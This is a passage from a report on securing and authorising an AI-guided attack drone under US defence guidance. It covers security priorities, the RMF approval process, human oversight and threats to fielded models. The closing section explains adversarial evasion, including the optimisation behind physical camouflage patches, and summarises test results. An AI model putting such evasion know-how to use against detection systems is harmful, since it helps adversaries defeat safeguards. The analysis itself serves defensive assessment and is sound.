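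### Where the two guides disagree

The Department of War calls availability "often the primary security objective" for control systems. By contrast, the Department of Defense wrote in the AI tailoring guide that confidentiality and integrity "are often the primary security objectives" for AI systems, because models need data security at every stage of their lives. Organisations must protect the model's input, training data and output as well as the system itself, or unauthorised people might be able to view the model and how it makes decisions.

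The two guides disagree about confidentiality and availability, but both rank integrity near the top, and both qualify their statements with "often". The Department of Defense also accepts that AI systems need availability, because they can give troops timely information, and says that the exact ratings depend on the system's mission and the information it handles.

The Department of the Air Force's *Civil Engineer Control Systems Cybersecurity* (2026), a mandatory memorandum of 7 August, states the difference more carefully. It places availability, operation and integrity "slightly above" the confidentiality of the data that control systems transmit, and asks for extensive security measures that do not sacrifice performance or reliability. The memorandum covers equipment such as power and water systems on bases. It excludes unmanned aircraft and control systems embedded in weapons, so it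 does not bind the drone's programme office. Still, "slightly above" sensibly describes a preference that might have to change with the circumstances.

In its advice on AI systems in use, the AI tailoring guide refers weapon programmes to the control systems guide for suitable priorities. While the network is still on the contractor's training computers, it is outside any control system, and there is a strong case for putting confidentiality and integrity first. On this reading, the priorities change when the network is installed in the drone. However, the weights still need to be kept secret after that, because they are just as valuable to an enemy on the drone's memory chip as they were on the contractor's computers.

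In the formal categorisation, officials rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and they could rate all three as high. These ratings would affect which controls the office has to consider, but an engineer could not use them to decide what the drone should do when two of the objectives require opposite actions.

### When an integrity check fails in flight

Suppose the drone's computer regularly calculates a fingerprint of the stored weights, a short number that changes if any weight changes, and compares it with the fingerprint the contractor supplied. Ten seconds before impact, the two do not match. The computer cannot distinguish between an intruder having altered the weights and a fault in the memory chip having changed a single bit, with no effect on what the network recognises.

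The drone continues its attack if availability comes first, but stops relying on the network if integrity does. The Department of War gives both objectives high priority in the control systems guide, so the AI tailoring guide is not the source of this conflict.

Some of the measures in the matrix can help. The Department of War suggests deciding in advance what state a system should enter when it fails and, for more critical systems, setting up automatic responses to integrity violations. On an assembly line, that state might be a stopped conveyor, but a small winged drone with a warhead can't stop in the air. If it aborts its mission and comes down, it may leave live explosives on the ground and an intact memory chip for the enemy to collect.

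The least disruptive solution is to run the check before launch, when rejecting one drone does little harm. The drone could also carry a second copy of the weights in read-only memory, which would fit the Department's advice to build in redundancy and keep earlier configurations for a system to return to.

If the check still fails in flight, the right response depends on the mission. A drone attacking a parked lorry should probably break off, because another drone can attack the lorry later. But an interceptor guided by the same network should probably continue towards a missile that is about to hit a ship. Breaking off would leave the ship exposed to a known danger, while the mismatch might be harmless.

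### When a patch would ground the fleet

Suppose engineers write a patch for a flaw that lets a malformed radio message restart a drone's computer. Every drone must then go through six weeks of testing, but the army needs the drones next week.

Availability is a reason both to patch the drones and to leave them as they are. Patching takes them out of service for six weeks, but leaving them unpatched lets an enemy disable them during an attack. In its guide, the Department of War tells organisations to apply patches in a timely manner "where feasible", but it omits "where feasible" when it repeats the instruction later. It consistently tells them to test changes away from the working system. The NASA oven fire, which followed a security patch, shows why this testing matters.

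The programme office could patch the whole fleet at once, patch half the drones at a time, or start with those going to places where the enemy is known to interfere with radio signals. It could also keep flying unpatched drones for a while. The Department expects organisations to mitigate a newly discovered vulnerability or document it as an accepted risk, and this is one of the fourteen activities with a high priority under every objective. The matrix therefore allows a delay, provided somebody records it and takes responsibility for it.

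A flaw in the neural network would be harder to fix than one in the radio software, which engineers can often correct by changing a few lines without affecting anything else. Retraining the network to remove one error can change its output on unrelated pictures. The office would therefore need to retest image recognition as well as security, so the fleet might be out of use for longer.

### When encryption slows recognition

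Encrypting the weights protects their confidentiality, but the computer has to decrypt them before using them. Suppose the camera takes a frame every 33 milliseconds, or 30 a second, and the network takes 25 milliseconds to process each one. If the computer decrypts the weights piece by piece for every frame and this adds 15 milliseconds, each frame takes 40 milliseconds, and the network can process only 25 a second. A drone flying at 40 metres a second would then travel 1.6 metres between corrections instead of 1.3. That may not matter against a parked lorry, but it could make the drone miss a turning vehicle.

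Engineers can avoid most of this delay by decrypting the weights once, when the drone powers up. Decryption then adds no delay during the attack flight. But a readable copy of the weights stays in working memory while the drone is running. The drone also has to carry the decryption key, because nobody is on board to type in a password.

A faster processor would help too. The Department of War makes adequate capacity, including computing power, a high priority for availability. Here, extra capacity would also support confidentiality, though it would cost money, add weight and shorten battery life. The Department's advice on encryption allows this kind of choice. It recommends cryptography "where determined necessary" and mentions device encryption as one way to protect stored data.

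The Department justifies this protection as a matter of integrity, because somebody who gains access to stored data might manipulate it. But stealing a neural network does damage even if the thief changes nothing.

### When the enemy captures the drone

If an enemy recovers a single-use attack drone that failed to explode, the confidentiality of its model weights becomes very important, because the enemy could study them to find weaknesses shared by every other drone with the same weights. The drone's availability no longer matters to its owners, since they never expected to get it back.

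The control systems guide is weakest here. Data leaks are not a high priority under any of the five objectives. Physical access is a high priority under all of them, but a programme office cannot control access to a drone lost behind enemy lines. The Department of War does give one useful warning in its explanation of PR.DS-3, the activity about tracking equipment. If a device leaves the system and nobody records the change, an attacker could use it to pass as an authorised part of the system. The drone's owners should therefore cancel its radio keys as soon as they lose it. This would help keep the enemy off the drone network, but would not protect the weights.

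In this case, the order of priorities in the AI tailoring guide is better. The drone could erase its weights when a sensor detects that somebody has opened its case. But a hard landing on a training flight might also trigger the sensor and disable a working drone. Making the sensor more sensitive protects confidentiality but reduces availability. Engineers can improve the sensor, but they will still have to decide how many working drones they are willing to lose to false alarms.

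The argument for accepting some losses is that a false alarm disables one drone, while stolen weights endanger the whole fleet until engineers retrain the network. The argument is weaker if they retrain it every few weeks, because a stolen copy would soon be out of date, or if the network is a publicly available model with little extra training, because the enemy could already get something similar.

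The drone therefore needs different priorities at different stages. During training, the office should put integrity and confidentiality first. Availability matters less in storage, when the office can take drones out of service for checks and patches. In flight, availability and integrity matter most, and after capture the priority is confidentiality. The weapons overlay would be a good place to record these priorities.

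### Whose safety the objective covers

The aim of "preventing injury, including loss of life" is straightforward for a water plant, but an attack drone that works as intended injures and kills people. The Department of War lists explosions among the harmful effects that a failed control system might cause, yet the drone is designed to cause them. A weapon's programme office therefore has to decide whose safety it should protect.

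On the narrowest reading, the safety objective covers the people who work with the drone. The Department describes the objective in terms of "personnel safety", and most of its examples involve staff in or around a facility. This reading would cover the technician who charges the battery, the soldier who launches the drone, and probably other friendly troops nearby, but not civilians driving past.

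The Department mentions loss of life and danger to public health when it introduces the detailed tables for this objective, so it cannot have meant to protect only its own staff. The objective cannot cover everyone either, because then the drone could never fulfil its purpose. The most sensible reading is that it covers everyone except those the operator has knowingly and lawfully chosen to attack.

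This reading fits Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons. The Department tells readers of the AI tailoring guide to use it with Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive aims in part to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as an attack on the wrong people, and it lists enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. An intruder who made the drone attack a bus would therefore cause both a safety failure and a security failure.

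If the programme office accepts this reading, it should make integrity checks and credentials high priorities for human safety.

Safety can also conflict with availability. A fuze that does not arm whenever anything looks wrong protects bystanders, but it may fail the soldiers who called for the attack. The Department suggests that the solution to a cybersecurity problem like this may be mechanical. For example, a fuze could have a physical lock that stays closed until the drone has flown a safe distance from its launcher. No change to the drone's software could open the lock early, so it would give the launch crew some protection even if an intruder controlled the computer, though it would not protect anyone near the target.

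### Human oversight and fallback

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's national cyber security centre published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took part. The agencies wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so it does not bind a weapons programme, but it is worth comparing with the drone because it deals directly with AI inside a control system.

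The agencies set out four principles: operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits their operational technology (OT), set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. People should stay involved in important decisions and remain responsible for safety. If the AI fails, it should not disrupt the process it supports, and staff should be able to carry on without it. The agencies also warn that staff who rely too heavily on automation may lose the skills they need when it stops working.

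The drone partly meets the advice on human oversight, because it cannot attack a target until the operator accepts it. But a plant operator who doubts an AI system's reading can often check a separate gauge or send somebody to inspect the equipment, whereas the drone's operator sees an already labeled picture from the same camera the network uses and may have only a few seconds to decide. The operator can also catch some mistakes much more easily than others. The operator has a chance to reject a tractor labeled as a tank, but if the network has learned to ignore rocket launchers, none will reach the console for review.

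An office could improve this oversight by sending the operator the full video as well as the network's proposals. After the flight, when there is no time pressure, people could also review a sample of frames in which the network found nothing. This review could reveal a blind spot before the next mission, though neither measure would make the operator an independent sensor.

Fallback is easy before launch. If the network fails a check, the crew can leave the drone on the ground or choose another weapon. In flight, the operator might be able to steer by the camera picture if the radio link still works and the operator has practised. The agencies' warning about lost skills applies here as much as in a power station. If the enemy jams the link, the operator loses manual control, and the drone can only follow preset instructions, such as to fly home or come down in an empty area.

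A fast missile has even fewer options if its network fails, because no person could steer it by hand in its last seconds and it cannot turn round and land. The Department of War calls human oversight an essential part of safety in most safety-critical operations. For such a missile, nearly all of that oversight has to take place before launch, when people test the network, approve it for certain kinds of target and decide what the missile should do after a failure.

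## How a weapon and its model are assessed and authorised

The drone's programme office gets its authorisation through the RMF. Department of Defense instruction 8510.01 divides the framework into seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. The steps contain 47 tasks, 18 of them in the prepare step, before anyone has chosen a security control.

### The drone's path through the seven steps

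During preparation, the office records what the drone is for, who has an interest in it and what information it handles. The authorising official sets the system's boundary, which could include both the drone and the operator's console or leave the console as a separate system. If the console is separate, the Department of Defense wants an interconnection security agreement between the two, partly so that network defenders do not mistake the AI system's traffic for an intruder's.

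Next, the system owner rates how much harm a breach would do, and the authorising official or a representative approves the ratings. The owner then selects controls, adjusts them and assigns each one to a machine, a place or a person. For example, the memory chip might encrypt stored data, and the depot guards might control physical access. The owner writes all this into a security plan, the official approves the plan, and the engineers implement it.

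An assessor then checks whether the controls work. The official chooses the assessor and must ensure the assessor is independent enough. Assessors can use results from the developers' and testers' own trials, so the drone does not have to repeat the same flight tests.

The official receives a package containing the security plan, the assessment report and the plans for fixing known flaws, and adds a written decision to it. The official can authorise the drone, authorise it with conditions, allow only testing for now, or refuse. The official may not delegate this decision. If the risk level is high or very high, the chief information officer of the service or agency must first record whether they agree. After the decision, the programme reviews the drone's security at least once a year, and the official can downgrade or revoke the authorisation at any time.

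The Department of Defense prefers to choose these officials from among the leaders of organisations responsible for a mission, not only from IT offices, because it wants people who can weigh security against operational need. Such an official may know the drone's mission much better than its neural network.

### Three separate ratings

The formal ratings follow the Committee on National Security Systems' *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022). A low rating means that a loss would do limited harm, a moderate rating serious harm, and a high rating severe or catastrophic harm.

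CNSSI 1253 keeps separate ratings for a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which gives 27 possible combinations. Its tables link each control to the objectives it serves, and an organisation starts with every control that any of the three ratings calls for. Civilian agencies rate the same three objectives but apply the highest rating to the whole system, which leaves only three possible results. A civilian system with one high rating and two low ones therefore starts with the full set of controls for a high-impact system.

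Suppose the office rates the drone's integrity and availability as high and its confidentiality as moderate. Lowering availability to low would remove controls that serve only availability, such as CP-7, which requires an alternate processing site. For the drone, that might be a second ground station. SC-28, which protects stored information, would remain because it serves confidentiality and integrity.

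The ratings depend on the list of information types the office drew up during preparation. An office that lists the drone's video, routes and radio keys but omits the weights will probably rate confidentiality too low, and later steps may not correct the mistake. The Department of Defense tells owners of AI systems to take particular care over this list. It also recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at every re-authorisation. For example, a later version of the network might label friendly vehicles as well as enemy ones, and its output would then reveal where friendly troops are.

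### A shorter route for the model

Under the Department of Defense's AI tailoring guide, a weapon and its model go through different processes. The drone goes through all seven steps and needs an authorisation to operate. The neural network is a component, so it goes through the Assess Only process and gets no authorisation of its own. Models use a form of Assess Only called "Assess and Incorporate", in which a team assesses the component and then incorporates it into a system that has, or will have, an authorisation.

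While the programme office takes the drone through the RMF, the model's developers collect evidence about the model and recommend ratings for it. When they finish, their evidence goes into the drone's package. A security control assessor reviews the combined package before it goes to the authorising official.

This arrangement makes sense because a file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it, so permission to operate the file alone would be of little use to a commander. It also lets an office replace the network without repeating the whole process for the motors and the fuze. However, assessors may wrongly treat the network like any other part, such as a battery, even though its behaviour is the hardest to predict.

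The Department wants models to come from an authorised development environment, and says that instruction 8510.01 covers systems used to develop models for its use. This wording could include the contractor's training computers, although contract rules normally govern a company's internal machines. The office should settle early which rules apply to those computers.

### What the evidence contains

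The Department of Defense asks for several kinds of evidence about a model. For the drone's network, they might look like this:

| Evidence | What it would record | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition source | The download site, the version of the pre-trained model and the contractor that trained it further | Tampering before the download |
| Training background | The pictures, who labelled them and when training ended | Labels that an intruder changed without touching the records |
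| Scan results | Known flaws in the software that runs the network | A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off |
| Software bill of materials | The software components and libraries in the product | The weights and training data, unless somebody adds them |
| Test results | How the network performs, including under simulated attack | Attacks that the testers did not try |

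The package should also include records of changes to the model and documents from its purchase.

Ordinary scans are the weakest item for this purpose because they look mainly for publicly catalogued software flaws. The relabelled rocket launchers would not be among those flaws, so a scanner would pass the weights as clean. The Department accepts that scanning is only one part of managing risk and points programmes to a separate catalogue of AI assurance tools, but these tools do not yet replace the ordinary scanners.

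If a scan finds a high or critical flaw, administrators must harden the computer that hosts the model, and the data scientists must then retest the model to make sure it still works properly. For example, a security update to a drone's operating system could slow the model down even though its weights have not changed.

The September 2026 instruction on software includes a requirement closer to the bill of materials. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The rule covers AI tools that help write code, but the drone's office could sensibly ask for the same record of the network itself.

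The Department of Defense says there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough, and tells developers to agree with the authorising official on what they must prove at each checkpoint. According to Federal News Network, McKeown, then the Department's security chief, described an earlier set of AI controls in 2024 as "a little bit more vague" than other overlays, "but it's a start". This flexibility suits a young technology, but it means that one official may ask for tests against deliberate deception while another accepts a clean scan and a good accuracy score.

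### Flaws that nobody has fixed

An authorised weapon may still have known flaws. The programme records them in a plan of action and milestones, which describes each flaw and how and when it will be fixed. One such flaw might be the readable copy of the weights in the drone's working memory, which the contractor expects to remove in fourteen months with a better processor. The plan would name the processor, the person responsible, the funding and the date. In the meantime, the official might authorise the drone on condition that units do not use it where the enemy is likely to recover it.

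The Department of Defense also requires such a plan when a programme has skipped steps or has too little evidence, and in those cases it allows only an authorisation with conditions. An official who accepts the risk of not monitoring an AI system must justify this in a plan and in a formal exception to policy. The drone could easily go unmonitored, because it may fly once, out of radio contact, and never return its records.

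Instruction 8510.01 requires the authorising official to tell operators about the possible effects of any remaining risks. If a programme delays a repair that seriously affects the weapon's survival in combat, it must also coordinate the delay with that official, those who set its requirements and the service's cyber forces.

Plans of action work less well for neural networks than for ordinary software. Installing a missing software patch has an obvious end point, but there may be no known repair that stops an enemy from ever fooling an image recogniser. Retraining it against one paint pattern may leave it vulnerable to others. Since a weakness like that has no realistic completion date, the plan should probably set a date for reviewing the risk and a restriction on use until then.

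### Many drones and several buyers

Type authorisation lets an official authorise a common version of a system and apply that authorisation to its copies in specified conditions, so nobody has to assess 600 identical drones one by one. The 2022 instruction does not mention type authorisation, but the Department of Defense makes NIST's publications the authoritative guidelines for the RMF, and NIST's guide to the framework, Special Publication 800-37, describes the method.

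Every copy of the weapon must match the version that the official authorised. If one brigade replaces the approved console with a commercial tablet, its drones no longer match. The copies must also be kept and used under the conditions assumed in the authorisation package. A package written for drones in a guarded depot does not support storing them in an unlocked shipping container.

If another service wants to buy the same drone, it can use the first service's evidence instead of paying for the same tests again. This practice is called reciprocity, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024) promotes it. For AI systems, the Department expects the second buyer to check that the evidence meets the needs of the new use. A network that passed its tests over farmland may do badly over a harbour.

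Under reciprocity, the receiving official normally still decides whether to deploy a system. The exception is enterprise systems, which serve the whole Department of Defense. The Department says that if its central risk committee accepts the risk of such a system on the Department's behalf, the receiving organisation "may not refuse to deploy the system". A recognition service shared by many weapons might be an enterprise system, but a brigade's drone ordinarily would not be.

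### The directive on autonomous weapons

The drone must also satisfy the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The drone is semi-autonomous because it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It therefore does not need the senior-level review that most autonomous weapons require before development and again before fielding, but it must still meet the directive's technical requirements.

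The directive calls for safeguards in proportion to what could happen if the weapon attacked the wrong target or an unauthorised person interfered with it. These include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that meets instruction 8500.01. The directive lists no controls of its own, so in practice meeting this clause means following the RMF.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the testing clauses require covered weapons to undergo both hardware and software tests. The tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A drone that has only been shown to recognise tanks on an empty test range does not meet this standard. The console must also be "readily understandable to trained operators".

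The directive also requires that any change to the weapon after initial operational testing, including one that comes from machine learning, go through verification and testing to show that critical safety features still work. Engineers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something, and must test any new operating state.

These clauses may change. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was due by 3 September 2026, so a programme office should check which text is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

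The memorandum's aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the Secretary what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing and verification. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Department has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review.

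The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate bill would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI in some detail, while the House version would give the Pentagon more discretion while requiring it to update the directive. It was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would reach final passage.

Part of the argument is about how to define a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing terms. CSIS would go further and treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A headquarters program that ranks targets from video and radio intercepts would then be part of a weapon system, even though it doesn't steer anything.

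### When the model changes or moves

Suppose the enemy introduces a new armoured car, and the contractor retrains the network to recognise it. The army wants the new weights on 600 drones already in service. The Department of Defense says that adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation. The security team must still assess the model, and the authorising official makes the final decision. If the risk posture has changed, the system "should need a new authorization".

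It is hard to tell whether retraining has changed the risk. The software around the network is unchanged, so the scan results will look much the same, but training may have altered every weight and created new blind spots. The office would do well to agree limits with the official in advance and refer any retrained network that falls outside them to the official. A network might stay within the limits if it has the same design and data suppliers and does no worse on a fixed set of test pictures, including some designed to deceive it. The Department already wants programmes to define the conditions for retraining before a model enters service, so the limits and those conditions could go into one document. The programme would still have to run the directive's regression tests.

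The update also has to reach the drones safely. Each drone compares its weights with a stored fingerprint, so the update must replace both. If an attacker can do the same, the attacker's network will pass the integrity check.

A network that keeps learning after it enters service is far harder to assess and authorise. Once its weights change, the evidence in the package describes weights that no longer exist, and the fingerprint is out of date. If 600 drones learn from different flights, they are no longer copies of one type. An enemy could also try to teach them something false. The Department of Defense does not forbid such learning, but it calls the decision about when learning stops "an operational risk consideration" and warns that the decision affects how an enemy can attack the model. Under the 2023 directive, each change to the weapon's operating state would call for more testing,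 which nobody can complete in the time between two video frames. The workable answer for the drone is to freeze the weights in flight, bring back recordings where possible, and retrain at a base where people can test the result.

Suppose the navy puts the same network into an interceptor missile that protects ships. The evidence about the network's source, training and software components still holds. The test results hold only in part, because the missile has a different camera, different targets and much less time. The protections that the network inherited from the drone's computer do not carry over. The missile's authorising official therefore has to make a separate decision, even if the weights file is identical.

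Weapons that use the same neural network also share its flaws. If the army finds that a certain pattern blinds the drone, the navy needs to know that day. The Department of Defense requires officials to record their decisions and make them available to all parties throughout a system's life, but this helps only if somebody has kept a list of every weapon that uses the network.

### Who answers for a network that can be fooled

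The Department of Defense states in the AI tailoring guide that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance, but these metrics should inform risk decisions". It makes sense not to hold them responsible for performance, because test organisations exist to find out whether weapons work, and an official who has to approve the encryption should not also have to decide whether 91 per cent accuracy on lorries is good enough. McKeown made the same distinction in 2024, when he said that many concerns about AI "are not cybersecurity".

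If an enemy paints a pattern on a tank so that the network no longer recognises it, the testers and the security team each have a reasonable argument for leaving the problem to the other. The testers can call it a security problem because an adversary caused it on purpose. The security team can call it a performance problem because nobody broke into anything, every security control worked and the model's weights are exactly as the contractor shipped them.

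One way to tell whether a failure is a security problem is to ask whether it needs an enemy to cause it. If a drone misses tanks in snow, that is a performance problem, but if it misses tanks because an enemy painted a pattern on them, that is also a security problem. This test works for most cases but not all, because an enemy who learns that the drone fails in snow can attack when it snows.

The guide does not separate security from performance. The Department lists bias and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, alongside data poisoning as threats to models in use. It also wants the model's performance results in the security package. Under instruction 8510.01, the official must decide whether the risk to operations and to individuals is acceptable. For an attack drone, the official almost certainly has to consider how easily an enemy can make it choose the wrong target.

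The most sensible division is for the programme manager to fix the flaw and the authorising official to accept any remaining risk. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.90* (2020) makes programme managers, and the authorities who decide on programmes, responsible for managing cyber risk during acquisition. The 2023 directive requires the weapon to work against adversaries who take countermeasures, so a network that can be fooled with a coat of paint has failed a programme requirement. If the manager cannot fix it, the official should treat it like any other unfixed flaw, impose conditions and warn the operators. On this reading of the sentence in the guide, the official does not have to answer for the network's accuracy but must still know how an enemy could exploit its mistakes. The Department has not said this outright, so a programme office should get the division in writing before the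 first test.

### What the 2025 construct changes

The five-phase construct that the Department announced in September 2025 keeps much of this procedure. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that officials had spent months promising to "blow up" the RMF. But in the diagram for the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, every phase corresponds to one or more RMF steps:

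| Phase | RMF steps |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select |
| Build | Implement |
| Test | Assess |
| Onboard | Authorise |
| Operations | Monitor |

The changes are in emphasis and speed. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* lists ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring of threats, and cyber survivability, which means keeping a system working through an attack. The training principle calls for better courses for "RMF practitioners", which suggests that the RMF is still in use.

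Faster, more automatic checks would suit a neural network that the contractor retrains every few weeks. The Department was already moving towards such checks with the continuous authorisation to operate, which relies on constant monitoring and active defence. Such monitoring is easier for a server than for a drone stored in a crate. When the Department published the AI tailoring guide in July 2025, it had not yet defined the criteria for continuous authorisation of AI systems.

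The diagram also links the build phase to initial operating capability, the point at which a unit can first use a system, and the test phase to full operating capability. It puts authorisation in the phase after testing. Taken literally, this order would let the drone reach its first users two phases before anyone authorised it, which instruction 8510.01 forbids. The labels probably come from software development, where an early version runs in a controlled setting, but a weapons programme should not treat them as permission to field a system without authorisation.

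So far, the construct has changed how the Department describes the process more than it has changed the rules. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, an advice page from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, still refers readers to instruction 8510.01 and includes a question about who their authorising official is.

### British practice

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation, in which a security specialist approved a finished system, with Secure by Design. The people who own and deliver a capability are now responsible for its security throughout its life, and a senior responsible owner answers for the risk. A British drone programme would therefore have no close equivalent of the American authorising official. Secure by Design applies to weapons as it does to other military capabilities, whether or not they are classed as control systems. The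 Ministry appears to have no general rule that classes weapons as control systems, as the American rule does.

The main British text for the model is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers safety, security, performance, law and ethics in one policy, and requires the main parts of the Ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. A British team would find it harder to argue that a network an enemy can fool is only a performance problem, because dependability includes both performance and security, but the team would still have to decide which of its members must fix the network.

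## Attacks on a model in a fielded weapon

The more easily an enemy can fool a drone's neural network, the more it matters who is responsible when that happens. Once the drone is in service, an enemy can also flood the network with decoys, study its outputs, break into the computer that runs it, or recover a drone that failed to explode.

The Department of Defense's AI tailoring guide lists 23 threats to AI systems in use. The department relied heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit research company MITRE maintains. According to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), MITRE's guidance on protecting AI systems, ATLAS draws on both real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. A technique can therefore be listed without anyone having used it against a weapon.

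The Department's list mixes aims, such as stealing intellectual property, with methods and weaknesses. It is easier to apply to the drone when sorted by what the attacker needs:

| What the attacker needs | Threats on the Department's list | Recommended controls that bear on them |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over the scene | Evading the model; flooding it with chaff; access to the physical environment; eroding the model's integrity; training that continues after deployment | SI-10, input validation; SI-15, output filtering; SI-4, monitoring |
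| Queries to the model | Access through the model's interface; use of a product that contains the model; taking information out through the interface; extracting, replicating or inverting the model; training a proxy; discovering its ontology (the labels it can give) or its family; inferring what was in the training data; verifying an attack; cost harvesting (wasting the owner's computing budget) | AC-3, access enforcement; SC-5, denial-of-service protection; SI-4, monitoring |
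| Access to the network | Denial of service; injection of commands or data; broken authentication or access control; misconfiguration | IA-3, device identification; AC-18, wireless access; SC-7, boundary protection; CM-6, configuration settings |
| The captured device | Full access to the model; theft of intellectual property | SC-28, protection of stored information; MP-6, media sanitisation; SI-20, tainting |

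Some threats fit more than one row. For example, an enemy can extract a model by querying it or by copying it from a captured memory chip. The Department gives one paragraph of mitigations for all 23 threats and a separate list of about 120 controls and enhancements. It does not match individual threats to mitigations or controls, so the right-hand column is an interpretation. Kressel and colleagues do match threats to controls, and they describe the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

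About a third of the Department's recommended controls concern who may log in and what they may do. These controls suit a server that many people use, but they don't prevent an enemy from painting a tank to fool the model, because that attack requires no login.

### How evasion works

Evasion means altering what a fielded model sees so that it gives a wrong output. Let x be a picture from the drone's camera and f(x) the network's output, such as "tank" and a position. The attacker looks for a change δ for which

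f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

while keeping δ either small or local. A small change may touch every pixel but moves none of them by more than a fixed amount, so a person looking at the picture notices nothing. A local change, which researchers call an adversarial patch, can be as garish as the attacker likes but has to stay inside a limited area. Such changes exist because training fits the network to its examples and does little to settle how it responds to patterns that no example contained.

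An enemy soldier can't edit the drone's pictures. He can paint the tank, but then the paint has to work in whatever picture the drone happens to take, from any height and in any light. The attacker's problem becomes one of averages: find the pattern p that minimises

E[s(t(p))]

where t stands for one set of viewing conditions, t(p) is the picture the camera takes of the painted tank under those conditions, s is the network's confidence that a tank is there, and E is the average over all the conditions the attacker expects.

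Physical conditions limit the attacker further. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals around three limits: the colours a particular printer can produce, the size of the flat panel a vehicle offers, and the fine detail a camera loses at height. The loss of detail is severe. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a decal two metres wide spans only about 36 pixels, and any finer detail disappears before the image reaches the network.

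### What physical tests have found

Published attack success rates from 2026 range from zero to 100 per cent, and much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the tests.

The 100 per cent figure comes from *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), where the detector missed the vehicle in every physical test picture. The researchers physically recreated their camouflaged vehicles with a projector and 3D-printed scenes, then photographed them with a phone. But the sample was small, and the phone stood close to the projector's line of sight to keep distortion low, whereas an enemy who paints a tank cannot control where the drone's camera will be.

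*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers covered an entire 1:18-scale model vehicle in printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances and in different surroundings. The camouflage succeeded 66 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the type of network. That rate is high, though lower than in simulation. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

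Shrestha and colleagues tested a single printed decal on the flat bed of a toy pickup truck. They photographed two die-cast vehicles with and without the decal, from distances corresponding to real heights of about 12 to 49 metres. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the range of heights they had simulated. The decal hid the vehicle in none of them, although the researchers had designed it with full access to the detector.

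The decal failed in all 21 attempts, but it may still work occasionally. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 13.3 per cent, the upper bound that Shrestha and colleagues report. In their simulation, the decal succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time with the camera looking nearly straight down, so the physical test was too small to contradict the simulation. They estimate that settling the question would take on the order of a hundred pairs.

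In their simulations, the decal's success against a network that labels every pixel of an overhead picture fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. It also fell as the camera tilted away from the vertical, reaching zero beyond 60 degrees. The decal barely worked at any height against detectors like the drone's network, which draw a box around each object.

The study also tested a control marking of the same size with no attack designed into it. On the four detectors, the decal hid the vehicle in 3 to 7 per cent of cases and the control did so in 1 to 5 per cent, so most of the decal's apparent success came from having any large marking on the roof.

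In the same study, a pattern fitted to a single picture, with no limit on its colours, erased 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A pattern that had to work on every vehicle and from every height erased 6.5 per cent, or 3 per cent if it also had to be printable. An enemy preparing for the drone needs a pattern that works generally, because nobody can know in advance which frame the camera will take. The striking pictures that papers in this field tend to print may therefore overstate what an enemy could achieve.

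Older studies disagree on how well patch attacks carry over from the computer to the physical world. Shrestha and colleagues report that Du and colleagues put patches on and around real cars and found that the attack did carry over. Hartnett and colleagues, in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), found physical attacks much harder to carry out from overhead than in previously studied settings, and Woo and Lee also reported a large gap between digital and physical results. Patterns worn by people may carry over better. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a printed shirt and trousers that researchers filmed from a drone, and reports that the pattern kept working as the wearer's pose, the angle and the distance changed.

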